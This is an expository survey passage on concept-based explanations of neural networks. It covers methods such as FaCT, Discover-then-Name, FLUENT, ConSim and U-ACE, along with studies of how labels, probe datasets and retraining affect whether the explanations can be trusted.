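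### FaCT: making the concepts part of the network

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues designed FaCT (Faithful Concept Traces) so that its concept contributions add up exactly to the logit, which removes the need for a surrogate. The sum is also exact at earlier layers, whereas SURF is limited to the last layer.

FaCT's explanation is exact for the modified network, but not for the original. Someone already using a trained ResNet-50 cannot apply FaCT to explain its predictions. They would have to replace it with a network of B-cos layers and an autoencoder, which may rely on different concepts. ACE, ICE and CRAFT explain the existing network, but only approximately.

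FaCT also differs from the bottleneck models in the CUB audit because nobody labels its concepts. Its autoencoder learns to rebuild activations, so there are no species-level labels that could lead it to predict "red wing" from a bird's head. Users can also trace a concept back to the image, because the same type of layer makes each concept's activation an exact sum of pixel contributions, without enlarging a coarse heatmap. If a concept that looks like "wing" depended mainly on the head, these contributions should show it.

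Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used the shared dictionary to examine a basketball photograph that the network had classified as volleyball. Four concepts, which looked like a ball, jerseys, a person in a shirt and limbs, contributed to both classes. Other concepts contributed to only one. ACE had also linked jerseys to basketball, but it cannot calculate how much the same concept adds to "volleyball" in a particular photograph.

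Even when the concepts' contributions add up exactly to the network's output, they do not show what would happen without the jerseys, because removing one concept can change the contributions of the others. To find out whether the network would still predict "volleyball", a user has to remove the jerseys and run it again. This again means choosing whether to set the concept's coefficient to zero, blur the region or use a new photograph.

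## Showing and naming concepts, and whether people understand them

A concept direction is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that people can't interpret directly. Researchers usually present it by showing the inputs that activate it most, marking where it is active in an image, or naming it. Each method leaves out part of what the direction does, and people may guess wrongly about the rest.

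### Example images and maps

ACE illustrates each concept with a few randomly chosen segments, and Ghorbani and colleagues print each segment above the photograph it came from. The photograph helps because an enlarged patch of black rubber is hard to identify until you see the wheel around it. Methods that use directions, such as ICE and sparse autoencoders, usually show the images with the highest coefficients instead.

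Showing only the images that activate a concept most strongly can make it look more specific than it is. Suppose a concept has a coefficient of about 5 for a few hundred close-ups of tyres and about 2 for many thousands of pictures of steering wheels, drain covers and dark plates. Someone who sees the top 12 images will call it "tyre", even though most of the images that activate it contain no tyre. Examples from the middle of the range would reveal the mistake.

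Example images also don't show which part of the picture matters. A photograph of a police van on a road could be a top example for either tyres or asphalt, and a map of where the concept is active would show which. But maps can mislead too, as with the "Elsewhere" concepts in DINOv2, which depend on a rabbit but are active on the grass around it. A text label is shorter than either display and lets people search a dictionary of thousands of concepts, but someone who sees only the label cannot check it.

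### Matching directions to words in CLIP

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Discover-then-Name* (2024), name concepts without asking a person or a language model to look at any images. Because CLIP places images and text in the same activation space, they can compare a direction found in images directly with a word. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the images from CC3M, a collection of captioned pictures, through CLIP's image encoder. The captions play no part.
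2. Train an SAE on the resulting activations. For the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, which outputs 1,024 numbers per image, they chose an SAE with 8,192 concepts.
3. Run the 20,000 most common English words through CLIP's text encoder. Its output for a word is the word's *embedding*.
4. Give each concept the word whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the concept's direction.

With $d_c$ for the direction of concept $c$, $V$ for the vocabulary and $T(v)$ for the embedding of word $v$, the name is

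$$\arg\max_{v \in V} \; \frac{d_c \cdot T(v)}{\lVert d_c \rVert \, \lVert T(v) \rVert} .$$

(The published formula has a minimum here, but the accompanying text describes choosing the highest similarity.)

Suppose a concept has the direction $(1, 0)$ in a two-dimensional space, where "tyre" has the embedding $(0.8, 0.6)$ and "road" has $(0.6, 0.8)$. Their similarities to the concept are 0.8 and 0.6, so the method names the concept "tyre". If the vocabulary doesn't include "tyre", the name becomes "road". The method always returns a word, however poor the best match is.

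Rao and colleagues show this effect with two concepts that were both named "bridge". When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, each concept got the specific name that fitted its images. When they removed "bridge" instead, the names became "prague" and "lisbon". Prague has a well-known arch bridge, and Lisbon has a well-known suspension bridge. Someone who saw only the label "prague" would probably think the model had recognised a city.

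To check the names, Rao and colleagues ran an internal survey that received 22 responses. Each question showed a concept's name and 12 images, four from each of three datasets, that activated the concept most. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether the images had something recognisable in common and whether the name described it. The survey covered 15 SAE concepts and, for comparison, nine of CLIP's own units, which an earlier method had named. People found the SAE concepts more consistent and generally better named.

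Survey participants rated concepts as less consistent when the direction was farther from the word used to label it. The similarity score is therefore a useful warning, but the result also makes many labels doubtful. The poorly rated group represented the 2,000 concepts with the lowest similarity, about a quarter of the dictionary, although the survey tested only five of them.

Results were less favourable on SUN Attributes, a dataset of scenes with 102 labelled attributes. Rao and colleagues used these attributes as the vocabulary and compared the concepts detected in each image with the labelled ones. They measured overlap as the number of attributes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 18.3%, compared with 22.0% for searching directly for the attribute names with CLIP. If an analyst already has a list of concepts, searching for them directly may therefore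 work better than discovering concepts and then naming them.

The names were still useful in an experiment with Waterbirds-100, whose training photographs always show land birds on land and water birds on water. Rao and colleagues trained a classifier that used five SAE concepts per class, then sorted the ten concepts by name. They put "sparrow" and "gull" in the bird group and left out "forest" and "beach". Removing the concepts that were not about birds raised overall test accuracy from 82.8% to 89.4%, and accuracy for water birds on land from 57.5% to 71.3%. Removing the bird concepts instead lowered overall accuracy to 60.8%. However, one of the ten concepts was named "clic", and sorting concepts into two groups doesn't require precise names.

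### Having a language model propose a label and test it

A fixed vocabulary of single words rules out labels such as "people holding fish". In *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024) therefore use a language model that accepts images to write the label. They apply the method to single neurons, but it needs only one number per image, so it would also work with concept coefficients.

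To propose a label, the method does the following:

1. Find the 50 images that activate the neuron most.
2. Keep the 36 that look most alike to CLIP, by choosing the subset with the smallest maximum distance between any two images. A neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and this step tries to isolate one of them.
3. Shrink the 36 images, arrange them in a grid, and ask the language model what they have in common. Hoang and colleagues used GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images.

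They then test the label on new images. A second language model names a broader category that includes the proposed concept, and five other members of that category. For "NFL team merchandise", an alternative is "tennis team merchandise". The language model writes captions that include the proposed concept but not the alternative, and others that do the reverse. An image generator turns these captions into 50 examples, $E_c$, and 50 counterexamples, $E_{\bar c}$. With $f(x)$ for the neuron's activation on image $x$, the score is

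$$s(c) = \frac{1}{|E_c|\,|E_{\bar c}|} \sum_{x_1 \in E_c} \; \sum_{x_2 \in E_{\bar c}} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_1) > f(x_2)\big] ,$$

which is the share of all 2,500 pairs in which the example activates the neuron more than the counterexample. A label unrelated to the neuron should score about 0.5. "NFL team merchandise" scored 0.984 for a neuron in CLIP, so the example won in 2,460 pairs.

In the final layer of a ResNet50, where each neuron represents an ImageNet class, the method labelled 99 of the first 100 neurons, while an earlier method, FALCON, labelled 11. These counts don't measure whether the labels were right. The method labelled the neuron for tench, a freshwater fish, "people holding fish". This could be a useful discovery about what the neuron detects, or it could only describe how people photograph tench.

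#### How a wrong label survives

Which mistakes the test can catch depends on the counterexamples. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 for golden retrievers, 4 for other dogs and 1 for other animals. If the proposed label is "corgi" and the counterexamples show cats and horses, every corgi activates the neuron more than every counterexample, so the wrong label scores 1. The score would fall to 0 if the counterexamples showed golden retrievers, and to about 0.5 if they showed other breeds. This is why Hoang and colleagues ask for close alternatives.

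Testing a label against close alternatives does not reveal when the label is too broad. For the same neuron, the label "dog" would be tested against counterexamples such as cats and horses, and it would score 1 because any dog activates the neuron more than those animals do. Something similar may have happened with the ResNet50, where the method gave the neurons for great white sharks, tiger sharks and hammerheads the same label, "sharks".

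A neuron with two meanings can also pass the test. If it responds to both football merchandise and fire engines, the filtering step may discard the fire engines before they reach the language model. Fire engines are also unlikely to be among the alternatives to football merchandise, so the test wouldn't reveal the second meaning either. The language models also make mistakes, such as suggesting "rectangles" as an alternative to "lines", even though a rectangle consists of lines.

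A label can also fit the images that activate a concept most strongly but be wrong for a particular photograph. Rao and colleagues found that a concept named "plane" was active in a picture of an airport terminal, and suggest that CLIP had learned to associate planes with terminals. An explanation that listed "plane" for this picture would imply that the model had detected an aircraft.

### Explanations in an expert's vocabulary

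Automatic labels may also use words that don't suit the reader. An entomologist identifies a bee by features such as pollen on its hind legs, so a discovered concept called "fuzzy yellow thing" would be of little help. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) presents FLUENT, which restricts explanations to concepts and rules that experts have written. Because FLUENT does not discover concepts, it cannot reveal that a network relies on something the experts left out.

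An expert rule specifies which concepts must be present or absent. The rule for a green metallic sweat bee requires a green head and thorax and pollen on the hind legs, and excludes a fuzzy body and dense hair on the hind legs. FLUENT trains a detector for each concept on labelled examples, then combines the detectors' outputs with the classifier's predicted label to choose the best-supported rule. In scoring the rules, it accounts for how often the classifier and each detector are wrong and how common each concept is.

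For a simplified example, suppose sweat bees are green and not fuzzy, bumblebees are fuzzy and not green, and each concept is present in half the images. The detectors are right 90% of the time and the classifier 80% of the time. If the classifier predicts "bumblebee" but the detectors find a green bee without fuzz, the two rules score

$$\text{sweat bee: } 0.2 \times (0.9 \times 0.5)^2 = 0.0405, \qquad \text{bumblebee: } 0.8 \times (0.1 \times 0.5)^2 = 0.002 .$$

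FLUENT divides each score by their total, which gives the sweat bee rule a confidence of about 95%.

To show where a required concept is, FLUENT blacks out one patch of the image at a time and highlights the patch whose removal lowers the detector's score most. If a concept is missing from the image, FLUENT finds a similar image that contains it and highlights it there. A reader who has never seen dense hair on a bee's legs can then see what is missing from the original.

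In the example above, the classifier predicted a bumblebee, but the explanation gave the rule for a sweat bee. In tests of 12 pretrained networks on real bee photographs, the selected rule's class was correct less often than the classifier's prediction, by 1.5 to 21.8 percentage points. With ConvNeXt V2-L, the classifier was right for 99.7% of the photographs and the rule for 85.8%, so for at least 13.9% of them the explanation gave reasons for a different class from the one the classifier predicted. The average confidence in the selected rule was still 0.967.

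The opposite happened on artificial images with a weak ResNet-50 classifier, where the rule implied the right class for 85.3% of the images and the classifier was right for only 39.0%. The rules are therefore useful as a second opinion, but they don't explain the classifier's prediction. Mirhaji and colleagues acknowledge that FLUENT does not reconstruct the classifier's reasoning, and they have not yet tested it with users. The bee results are also weakened because, as in CUB, every image of a class has the same concept labels, whether or not the features are visible.

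### Whether people recognise the concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues ran two experiments with 30 participants to test whether ACE's concepts made sense to people. In the first, participants saw six images per question and picked the one that did not belong. Fifteen questions used ACE's concepts and 15 used concepts from Broden, the hand-labelled collection. Participants were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for Broden's, compared with about 17% for guessing.

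These results show that the groups were coherent, but not that ACE's concepts were better than the hand-labelled ones. Participants averaged 14.9 correct answers out of 15 for ACE's concepts and 14.6 for the hand-labelled ones, so the questions were too easy to reveal much difference. ACE also had an advantage because it keeps only the segments closest to the centre of each cluster. Even a network with random weights might do fairly well on this test, since CRAFT found groups of similar colours when it was run on such a network.

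In the second experiment, participants saw four segments of one concept and four random segments from the same class, along with the source photographs, and chose the more meaningful set. They chose the concept 95.6% of the time. This comparison is easy because random segments usually have nothing in common. People did much worse with ACE's concepts in HU-MCD's user study, where they had to tell concepts from the same class apart.

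Participants also described the set they chose in one word. On average, 56% (55% in a figure caption) used the most common word or a synonym, and the two most common words accounted for 77% of the answers. People can agree that a group of images belongs together without agreeing on what the concept is. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". Both descriptions fit the pictures, but a network that detects faces may miss a person who is facing away.

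#### Measuring readability in language models

A language model can have thousands of concepts, so asking 30 people about each one is impractical. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, instead estimate how readable a concept is from the text that activates it. They record how strongly each token (a word or part of a word) activates the concept in a large set of texts. For the strongest tokens, they remove the surrounding words one at a time to find the ones that affect the activation most. They then measure how closely related the collected words are.

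A concept that responds to "addr", "IP" and "systems" is easy to understand because all three relate to computer networks. Li and colleagues tried four measures of how related such words are. Two count how often the words occur together, and two compare their embeddings. They also measured relatedness among the words that the model becomes most likely to produce when the concept is highly active.

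A language model can instead write a label from the examples that activate a concept most strongly, then use the label to guess how strongly other texts activate it. Closer guesses mean a better score. Li and colleagues note that earlier work used fewer than 100 text samples per concept for this approach and fewer than 20 for human ratings, while their measures can use more than 2,000.

The reliability checks tested whether repeating each measurement gave similar results, with a correlation of 0.9 as the usual minimum, and whether results agreed across different parts of the data. The language-model score failed these checks, as did the two measures that count how often input words occur together. The measures based on embeddings passed and correlated highly with human ratings. They are useful for filtering out incoherent concepts, but they don't produce a label, so they don't measure whether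 a person would name the concept correctly.

### Whether people can predict the model

Someone may recognise "jersey" as a concept and still not know what the network will predict for a photograph of a basketball on an empty court. *Simulatability* measures how well people can predict a model's answers. Participants study the model's predictions and explanations, then guess its answers for new inputs. They have to match the model's answer even when it is wrong.

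Fel, Picard and colleagues used a test of this kind to evaluate CRAFT on three datasets. In one, people had to predict how a classifier would distinguish huskies from wolves. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis that includes the study, says the study's score measures whether explanations help people find rules that also work for unseen images. Each dataset had three sessions, so the researchers could follow how participants learned. CRAFT brought a significant improvement in two of the three scenarios. This is stronger evidence of usefulness than the tests of CRAFT's sub-concepts, in which people only had to group similar crops. The study also tested a version that showed the concepts without their maps, to measure how much the maps helped.

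#### ConSim: a language model in place of the user

Comparing many methods in this way would take a lot of participants. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, replace them with a language model, which they call the simulator. It tries to predict the outputs of text classifiers that, for example, infer someone's profession from a short biography. Each experiment has three phases:

1. The simulator reads a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that matter most for each class.
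2. It sees example texts with the classifier's predictions and, in some versions, the concepts behind each prediction.
3. It predicts the classifier's answers for new texts without any explanation, because an explanation could reveal the answer.

The score is the share of the classifier's answers that the simulator predicts correctly. Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 experiments with GPT-4o-mini, covering four datasets and five classifiers, for about $7. They compared NMF, SAEs, PCA, singular value decomposition (SVD) and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose coefficients are statistically independent. For baselines, they either used the layer's own units as concepts or gave no explanation.

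Scores from different tasks are not comparable, so the researchers ranked each method by how many other methods it beat in head-to-head comparisons. They then repeated a smaller set of experiments with two Gemini models.

| | All experiments, GPT-4o-mini | Smaller set, GPT-4o-mini | Smaller set, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Smaller set, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SAE | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
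| ICA | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Layer's own units | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| No explanation | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| PCA | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| SVD | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

NMF ranked first throughout, and it had also outperformed PCA in ICE's user study. But the layer's own units ranked above ICA in the smaller set and roughly level with SAEs, so discovering new directions did not always help. Poché and colleagues write that PCA fell below both baselines in the smaller set too, but their published ranks place it above giving no explanation with all three simulators. The ranks also don't show how large the differences were.

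They also compared two ways of describing concepts. One lists the five words that activate a concept most and, if the concept can take negative values, the five that activate it least. The other uses o1, an OpenAI language model, to write a set of possible labels with example sentences, then gives each concept the label whose sentence activates it most. The word lists worked better overall.

The explanations helped only when the researchers hid the class names, for example by replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0". With the real names, GPT-4o-mini predicted the classifier's answers about equally well with or without explanations. Poché and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o-mini was solving the task itself and ignoring the concepts. They also acknowledge that nobody has shown that people would rank the methods the same way.

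#### Solving the task without the explanation

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) investigated this suspicion with newer simulators in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They broadly reproduced the ranking, with SAEs, ICA and a variant of NMF above the no-explanation baseline and PCA and SVD near the bottom. When the class names were visible, explanations slightly helped three of the four simulators, but Llama-3.1-8B showed the reverse pattern.

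A simulator that received only the task description and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets. The classifier got half of the test inputs wrong, so a simulator that always gave the correct answer would score 0.5. To reach 0.7, the simulator must match at least 40% of the classifier's errors, since $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$. It probably matched them because the same texts misled both models.

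The content of the explanations often made little difference to a method's score. In one task with the classes dentist, physician and surgeon, the SAE's concept for "dentist" was labeled with words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". The SVD explanation listed "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against the class. A person would find the SAE's words far more helpful, but both methods had an average score of 0.712.

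Hiding the class names creates a different problem, because an explanation can then help the simulator just by revealing them. To demonstrate this, Poché and colleagues invented an explanation that uses the classes themselves as concepts. For example, it links "Class_0" to the concept "surgeon", which reveals the hidden name but nothing about how the classifier works. This explanation beat every real method. The gains in the original experiments may therefore have come partly from words that revealed the class names, and NMF could have led because its words revealed them more clearly.

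Explanations helped most when the task was hard, such as distinguishing anger from annoyance in short comments. The simulators in these experiments had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step, so larger models might make better use of the concepts. For future tests, Poché and colleagues recommend including more inputs that the classifier gets wrong, because knowing the right answer does not help predict the classifier's output on them.

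## How explanations vary with the dataset, the concept set and the training run

Two analysts can apply the same method to the same network and get different explanations if they run it on different images. These images form the *probe dataset*, which need not be the network's training data. Methods that start from a list of concepts usually need images with concept labels. Few such datasets exist, so analysts often use one that is available even if its images look unlike those the network was trained on.

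### One network, two probe datasets

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, measured how much explanations depend on the probe dataset. They used two probe datasets, ADE20K (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), to explain a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Both datasets are subsets of Broden and have labels for objects and their parts.

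They tried three methods. The first fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from the concept labels of each image. These were the most important concepts for four of the scenes:

| Scene | With ADE20K | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
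| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20K's. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or animal on a bed and little else, while ADE20K's show the whole room. A linear model fitted to these images describes both the network's behaviour and the correlations in the images.

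The second method, NetDissect, labels a neuron with the concept whose labelled regions best match the regions where the neuron is active. It gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels with the two datasets, according to the main text, although the appendix lists 69. For example, it labelled neuron 239 "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal.

Perhaps this neuron responds to both. Ramaswamy and colleagues think such neurons are rare, because only 7 of the 69 had an overlap score above 0.04 for both of their labels on the same dataset. But this check misses neurons with two meanings when one of the meanings is rare in the dataset. The score is the area shared by the neuron and the concept, divided by the total area that either covers. If 98% of a neuron's active area in ADE20K is pool tables and 2% is horses, its score for "horse" can't exceed 0.02, even if it responds to every horse.

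For the third method, TCAV, they trained one CAV per dataset for each of 32 concepts. The CAVs detected their concepts well, ranking an image with the concept above one without it about 92% of the time for ADE20K and 88% for Pascal. Yet the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.087 (the paper's main text gives 0.078), not much more than two random directions would have.

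This result needs a control, because two CAVs trained on different halves of ADE20K would also differ, and the paper doesn't report by how much. It also doesn't report whether a CAV from one dataset detects the concept in the other, or whether the TCAV scores changed. Very different directions can separate the same images equally well, so low similarity alone doesn't show that the explanation would change.

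In their appendix, Ramaswamy and colleagues test whether a probe dataset suits a network by discarding the network's final layer and training a new one on the probe images to imitate the original predictions. If the network's own activations can't reproduce its predictions on these images, a short list of concepts is unlikely to do better. The new layer matched 75.7% of the original predictions with ADE20K and 63.7% with Pascal. Part of the gap may be because ADE20K has almost twice as many images. The figure was 89.3% for a concept bottleneck model of birds, where the probe images were like the training images.

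Discovery methods need no concept labels, so an analyst can use the network's own training images, as ACE does. But the concepts come from whichever images the analyst picks. A method run on Pascal's bedroom images might well return sleeping dogs as a concept. SAE dictionaries change considerably when even 5% of the data changes.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining "bathroom" with "toilet" suggests that the network recognises toilets and uses them to recognise bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubt this when toilets are harder to recognise than bathrooms. To compare how hard concepts and classes are to recognise, they trained a linear classifier for each concept on the activations of an ImageNet network and measured its average precision, which is high if the classifier ranks images with the concept above the others. They adjusted the scores for how common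 each concept or class is.

The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For the bird dataset CUB, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. They also used a method that splits a class's weights into concept directions to find the five most important concepts for each of ten scenes. Every scene had at least one concept harder to learn than the scene itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while its concepts ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door".

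Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn. This is too strong, because a network can combine weak evidence. If five independent concept detectors are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 84% of the time, so the class is easier to recognise than any of its concepts. Their comparison of classes with concepts also favours the classes, because a whole network learned to recognise the scenes, while only a linear classifier learned each concept, in some cases from barely more than ten positive examples.

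This finding mainly concerns labelled concepts. A discovery method calculates its concepts from the network's activations, so the network represents them by construction. The problem can return when someone names them, because a direction named "toilet" may detect only white curved surfaces.

### How many concepts people can handle

In the last part of the study, 125 people on Mechanical Turk looked at photographs and ticked the concepts they could see. The interface calculated a score for each of four scenes from their ticks, and they guessed which scene the network had predicted. Separate groups worked with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. A fourth group saw ten example photographs per scene instead of concepts.

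| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts present that people ticked | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Median time per image | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Network's prediction identified | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

Random guessing would give 25% in the last row. For the concept groups, the answer counted in that row is the scene that scores highest based on the concepts a person ticked, not the scene the person guessed. The researchers used only images for which ticking the concepts correctly gives the right answer, so the errors come from misjudging which concepts are present. People took longer with concepts than with example photographs and were hardly more accurate.

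Participants then chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, after seeing that longer ones explained more of the predictions. Of the choices, 82% were for 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% were for 64. From this, Ramaswamy and colleagues derive a limit of 32 concepts. The limit is based mostly on these preferences, because nobody did the ticking task with more than 32 concepts. Recognition already worsened between 8 and 16 concepts, while accuracy stayed level throughout.

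For discovered concepts, the limit should apply to the number a person sees at once. A dictionary of 32,000 concepts can give short explanations if only a few matter for each prediction. People don't have to tick discovered concepts, because the network's activations supply the coefficients, but they have to work out what each concept means, which is harder than reading a label such as "lamp".

### U-ACE: allowing for uncertainty

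Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023) respond to these problems in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* by estimating how uncertain each importance score is. Their method, U-ACE, starts with a list of concept names and a probe dataset without concept labels, and uses CLIP to score how well each name fits each image. Despite the similar name, U-ACE does not discover concepts as ACE does.

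An explanation can be uncertain for two reasons. A concept may be hard to detect, either because it is ambiguous in the image or because the network does not represent it. The concept may also be missing from the probe dataset, which leaves no evidence about its importance.

For the first kind, U-ACE calculates two angles. The angle $\theta_k$ between CLIP's representations of the image and of the name of concept $k$ is small if the name fits the image. The second angle, $\alpha_k$, is the same for all images. U-ACE looks for the direction in the explained network that best reproduces CLIP's scores for the concept across the probe dataset, and $\alpha_k$ is small if the match is good. The concept's strength in image $x$ then lies within $m_k(x) \pm s_k(x)$, where

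$$m_k(x) = \cos\theta_k \cos\alpha_k, \qquad s_k(x) = \sin\theta_k \sin\alpha_k .$$

If $\theta_k$ is 60° and the match is perfect, the strength is exactly 0.5. If $\alpha_k$ is also 60°, the strength is $0.25 \pm 0.75$, so it could be anything from −0.5 to 1.

U-ACE then fits a linear model that predicts the class's logit $y_i$ for each image from the concept strengths. With $\epsilon_k$ for the average of $s_k$ over the images, its weights $w$ minimize

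$$\beta \sum_i \big(y_i - w \cdot m(x_i)\big)^2 + \frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_k \epsilon_k^2\, w_k^2 .$$

The second term penalizes large weights on noisy concepts. U-ACE tunes $\beta$ and $\lambda$ on the probe dataset. Piratla and colleagues derive the weights as a Bayesian estimate, which also gives a variance for each weight. To rank concepts, they divide each weight by its standard deviation.

#### Changing the mix of colours

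The U-ACE paper tests its method on a problem with a known answer, using a small network trained to separate plain red and green images from plain blue and white ones. All four colours were equally common in training, so red and green should matter equally. The paper then keeps the network and the concept names fixed and changes only the mix of colours in the probe dataset.

When red or green was missing from the probe dataset, most methods gave the missing colour the wrong importance. Depending on the dataset, a user would have concluded that red mattered more than green or the reverse. U-ACE gave a large uncertainty for the missing colour, and the difference in importance between red and green was not statistically significant. Piratla and colleagues plot these results but do not give numerical values.

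Estimating uncertainty helps only if the reader sees the estimates. Piratla and colleagues note that U-ACE gives near-zero importance to rare or missing concepts. Someone who saw only the ranking would think that red was unimportant, when the probe dataset contained too little evidence to tell.

#### Changing the list of concepts

The list of concepts can also cause errors. In another test with the same colours, the concepts were "red or blue", "blue or red", "green or blue" and "blue or green". None of them helps to separate the classes, so all should score about zero. A linear model fitted to CLIP's scores gave "red or blue" −75.4 and "blue or red" 21.9, while U-ACE gave them 0.1 and 0.

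Such large weights arise when two concepts are almost the same. Suppose the logit depends only on a direction $u$, and two concepts both point almost entirely along an irrelevant direction $v$:

$$c_1 = 0.02u + 0.98v, \qquad c_2 = 0.01u + 0.99v .$$

Then $99c_1 - 98c_2 = u$, so a linear model can predict the logit perfectly by giving both irrelevant concepts very large weights. The extra penalty in U-ACE prevents this.

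Long concept lists carry a different risk, that an irrelevant concept will outrank the relevant one by chance. If each of 50 irrelevant concepts independently has a 2% chance of doing so, the relevant concept stays first only 36% of the time. When Piratla and colleagues added up to 50 animal names to the concepts for a network that distinguishes cars from planes, U-ACE kept the relevant concepts near the top, while two linear methods ranked them lower as the list grew. Knockoffs reduce this risk by comparing each concept with a decoy.

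#### Back to ADE20K and Pascal

Piratla and colleagues also repeated the comparison of ADE20K and Pascal with 730 concepts and 50 scenes. They converted each concept's rank to a number between 0 and 1 and measured how far it moved between the datasets. The average change was 0.19 for U-ACE, 0.32 and 0.33 for two linear methods that use CLIP, and 0.41 for TCAV. If a concept at the top of one list had a random rank in the other, the expected change would be about 0.5.

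A linear model that used human concept labels also moved by 0.41, so accurate labels don't solve the problem. Ties may inflate that figure, because this kind of model gives many concepts a weight of exactly zero, and concepts with equal scores were put in alphabetical order.

Stability alone is weak evidence for U-ACE, since a method that scored every concept zero would be perfectly stable. U-ACE also found known misleading cues in an ImageNet classifier, such as a door for the class "doormat", which is better evidence. It ranked the known cue among the top 50 of 2,020 candidate words for 36 of 40 classes, compared with 31 and 29 for the two linear methods.

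### Repeating the analysis on object detectors

An explanation can change even if the network and the images stay the same, because training a CAV involves random choices. In *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) measured this in three image classifiers and three object detectors. For the detectors, they used ICE to discover concepts in pictures of people and kept three that looked like heads, torsos and legs. They made 100 examples of each concept by pasting patches of it onto random noise.

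They trained each CAV 15 times and defined its stability as

$$\text{stability} = \text{average } F_1 \times \text{average cosine similarity between runs},$$

where $F_1$ measures how well the CAV tells its concept from the others. Both parts are necessary. At one layer of the detector YOLOv5, CAVs trained on the full grid of activations had an $F_1$ of 0.941 but a similarity of only 0.664, so accurate classifiers still pointed in noticeably different directions.

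Averaging the activations over all grid positions first, as CRAFT does, made the CAVs much more stable. At the earliest layer tested in YOLOv5, stability rose from 0.199 to 0.732. With averaging, the best layer in each of the six networks reached between 0.876 and 0.915. The position of that layer differed between networks, but it was usually in the middle or later. More examples also improved stability, with little gain beyond 40 to 60 per concept.

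They also checked the derivatives that TCAV uses, in one detector and one classifier. Averaging the gradient over 50 slightly noisy copies of each image changed the sign of a concept's effect in at most 10% of cases. The size of the effect changed by up to 31% at an early layer of the classifier but by less than 1% at the last layer tested. They did not retrain the networks in any of these experiments.

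### Significant results that disappear after retraining

Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, retrained a network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in ten-second segments of 84 day-long electrocardiogram (ECG) recordings. They used TCAV at three depths in the network to test three concepts: irregular timing between heartbeats, abnormal beats, and distance in time from a change of rhythm.

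For each of the nine combinations, they trained 200 CAVs on different samples and compared their scores with those of CAVs trained on random labels. Irregular timing partly defines atrial fibrillation, so a CAV might only be detecting the diagnosis. To control for this, they retrained the CAVs on only the ten-second pieces labelled as free of fibrillation. Eight of the nine results were significant with this control, each with $p < 0.001$.

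They then trained the same network four more times, changing only the starting weights and the order of the training data, and repeated the controlled analysis. The last three columns count the retrained networks.

| Concept | Depth | Original effect | Same direction | Opposite direction | Not significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | Early | + | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| | Middle | − | 1 | 2 | 1 |
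| | Final | + | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Abnormal beats | Early | + | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| | Middle | − | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| | Final | + | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Distance from rhythm change | Early | + | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| | Middle | not significant | – | – | – |
| | Final | − | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Four of the eight significant results reversed in at least two retrained networks. Jennah and colleagues count three results as replicated, but only two meet their rule, which requires a significant result in the original network too. The third, distance from a rhythm change at the middle depth, was significant only in the retrained networks.

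The p-values can be tiny despite the reversals because drawing 200 samples tests only whether the effect is reliable within one network. The reversals don't prove that the original explanation was wrong, since the five networks may really use the concepts differently. The study gives the accuracy of only one network, so the others might also have been worse at the task.

*The Explainability Illusion* (2026) gives separate evidence that networks trained in the same way can differ internally. It tested a different kind of explanation, one that decodes individual image patches in vision transformers. In one experiment, training with three seeds on the same data distribution gave three different outcomes, which the paper calls aligned, inverted and unexplainable.

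### A procedure for checking an explanation

These studies suggest changing one factor at a time, starting with the one that should affect explanations least. None establishes a general threshold for too much change, so the change measured in the first step has to serve as the baseline.

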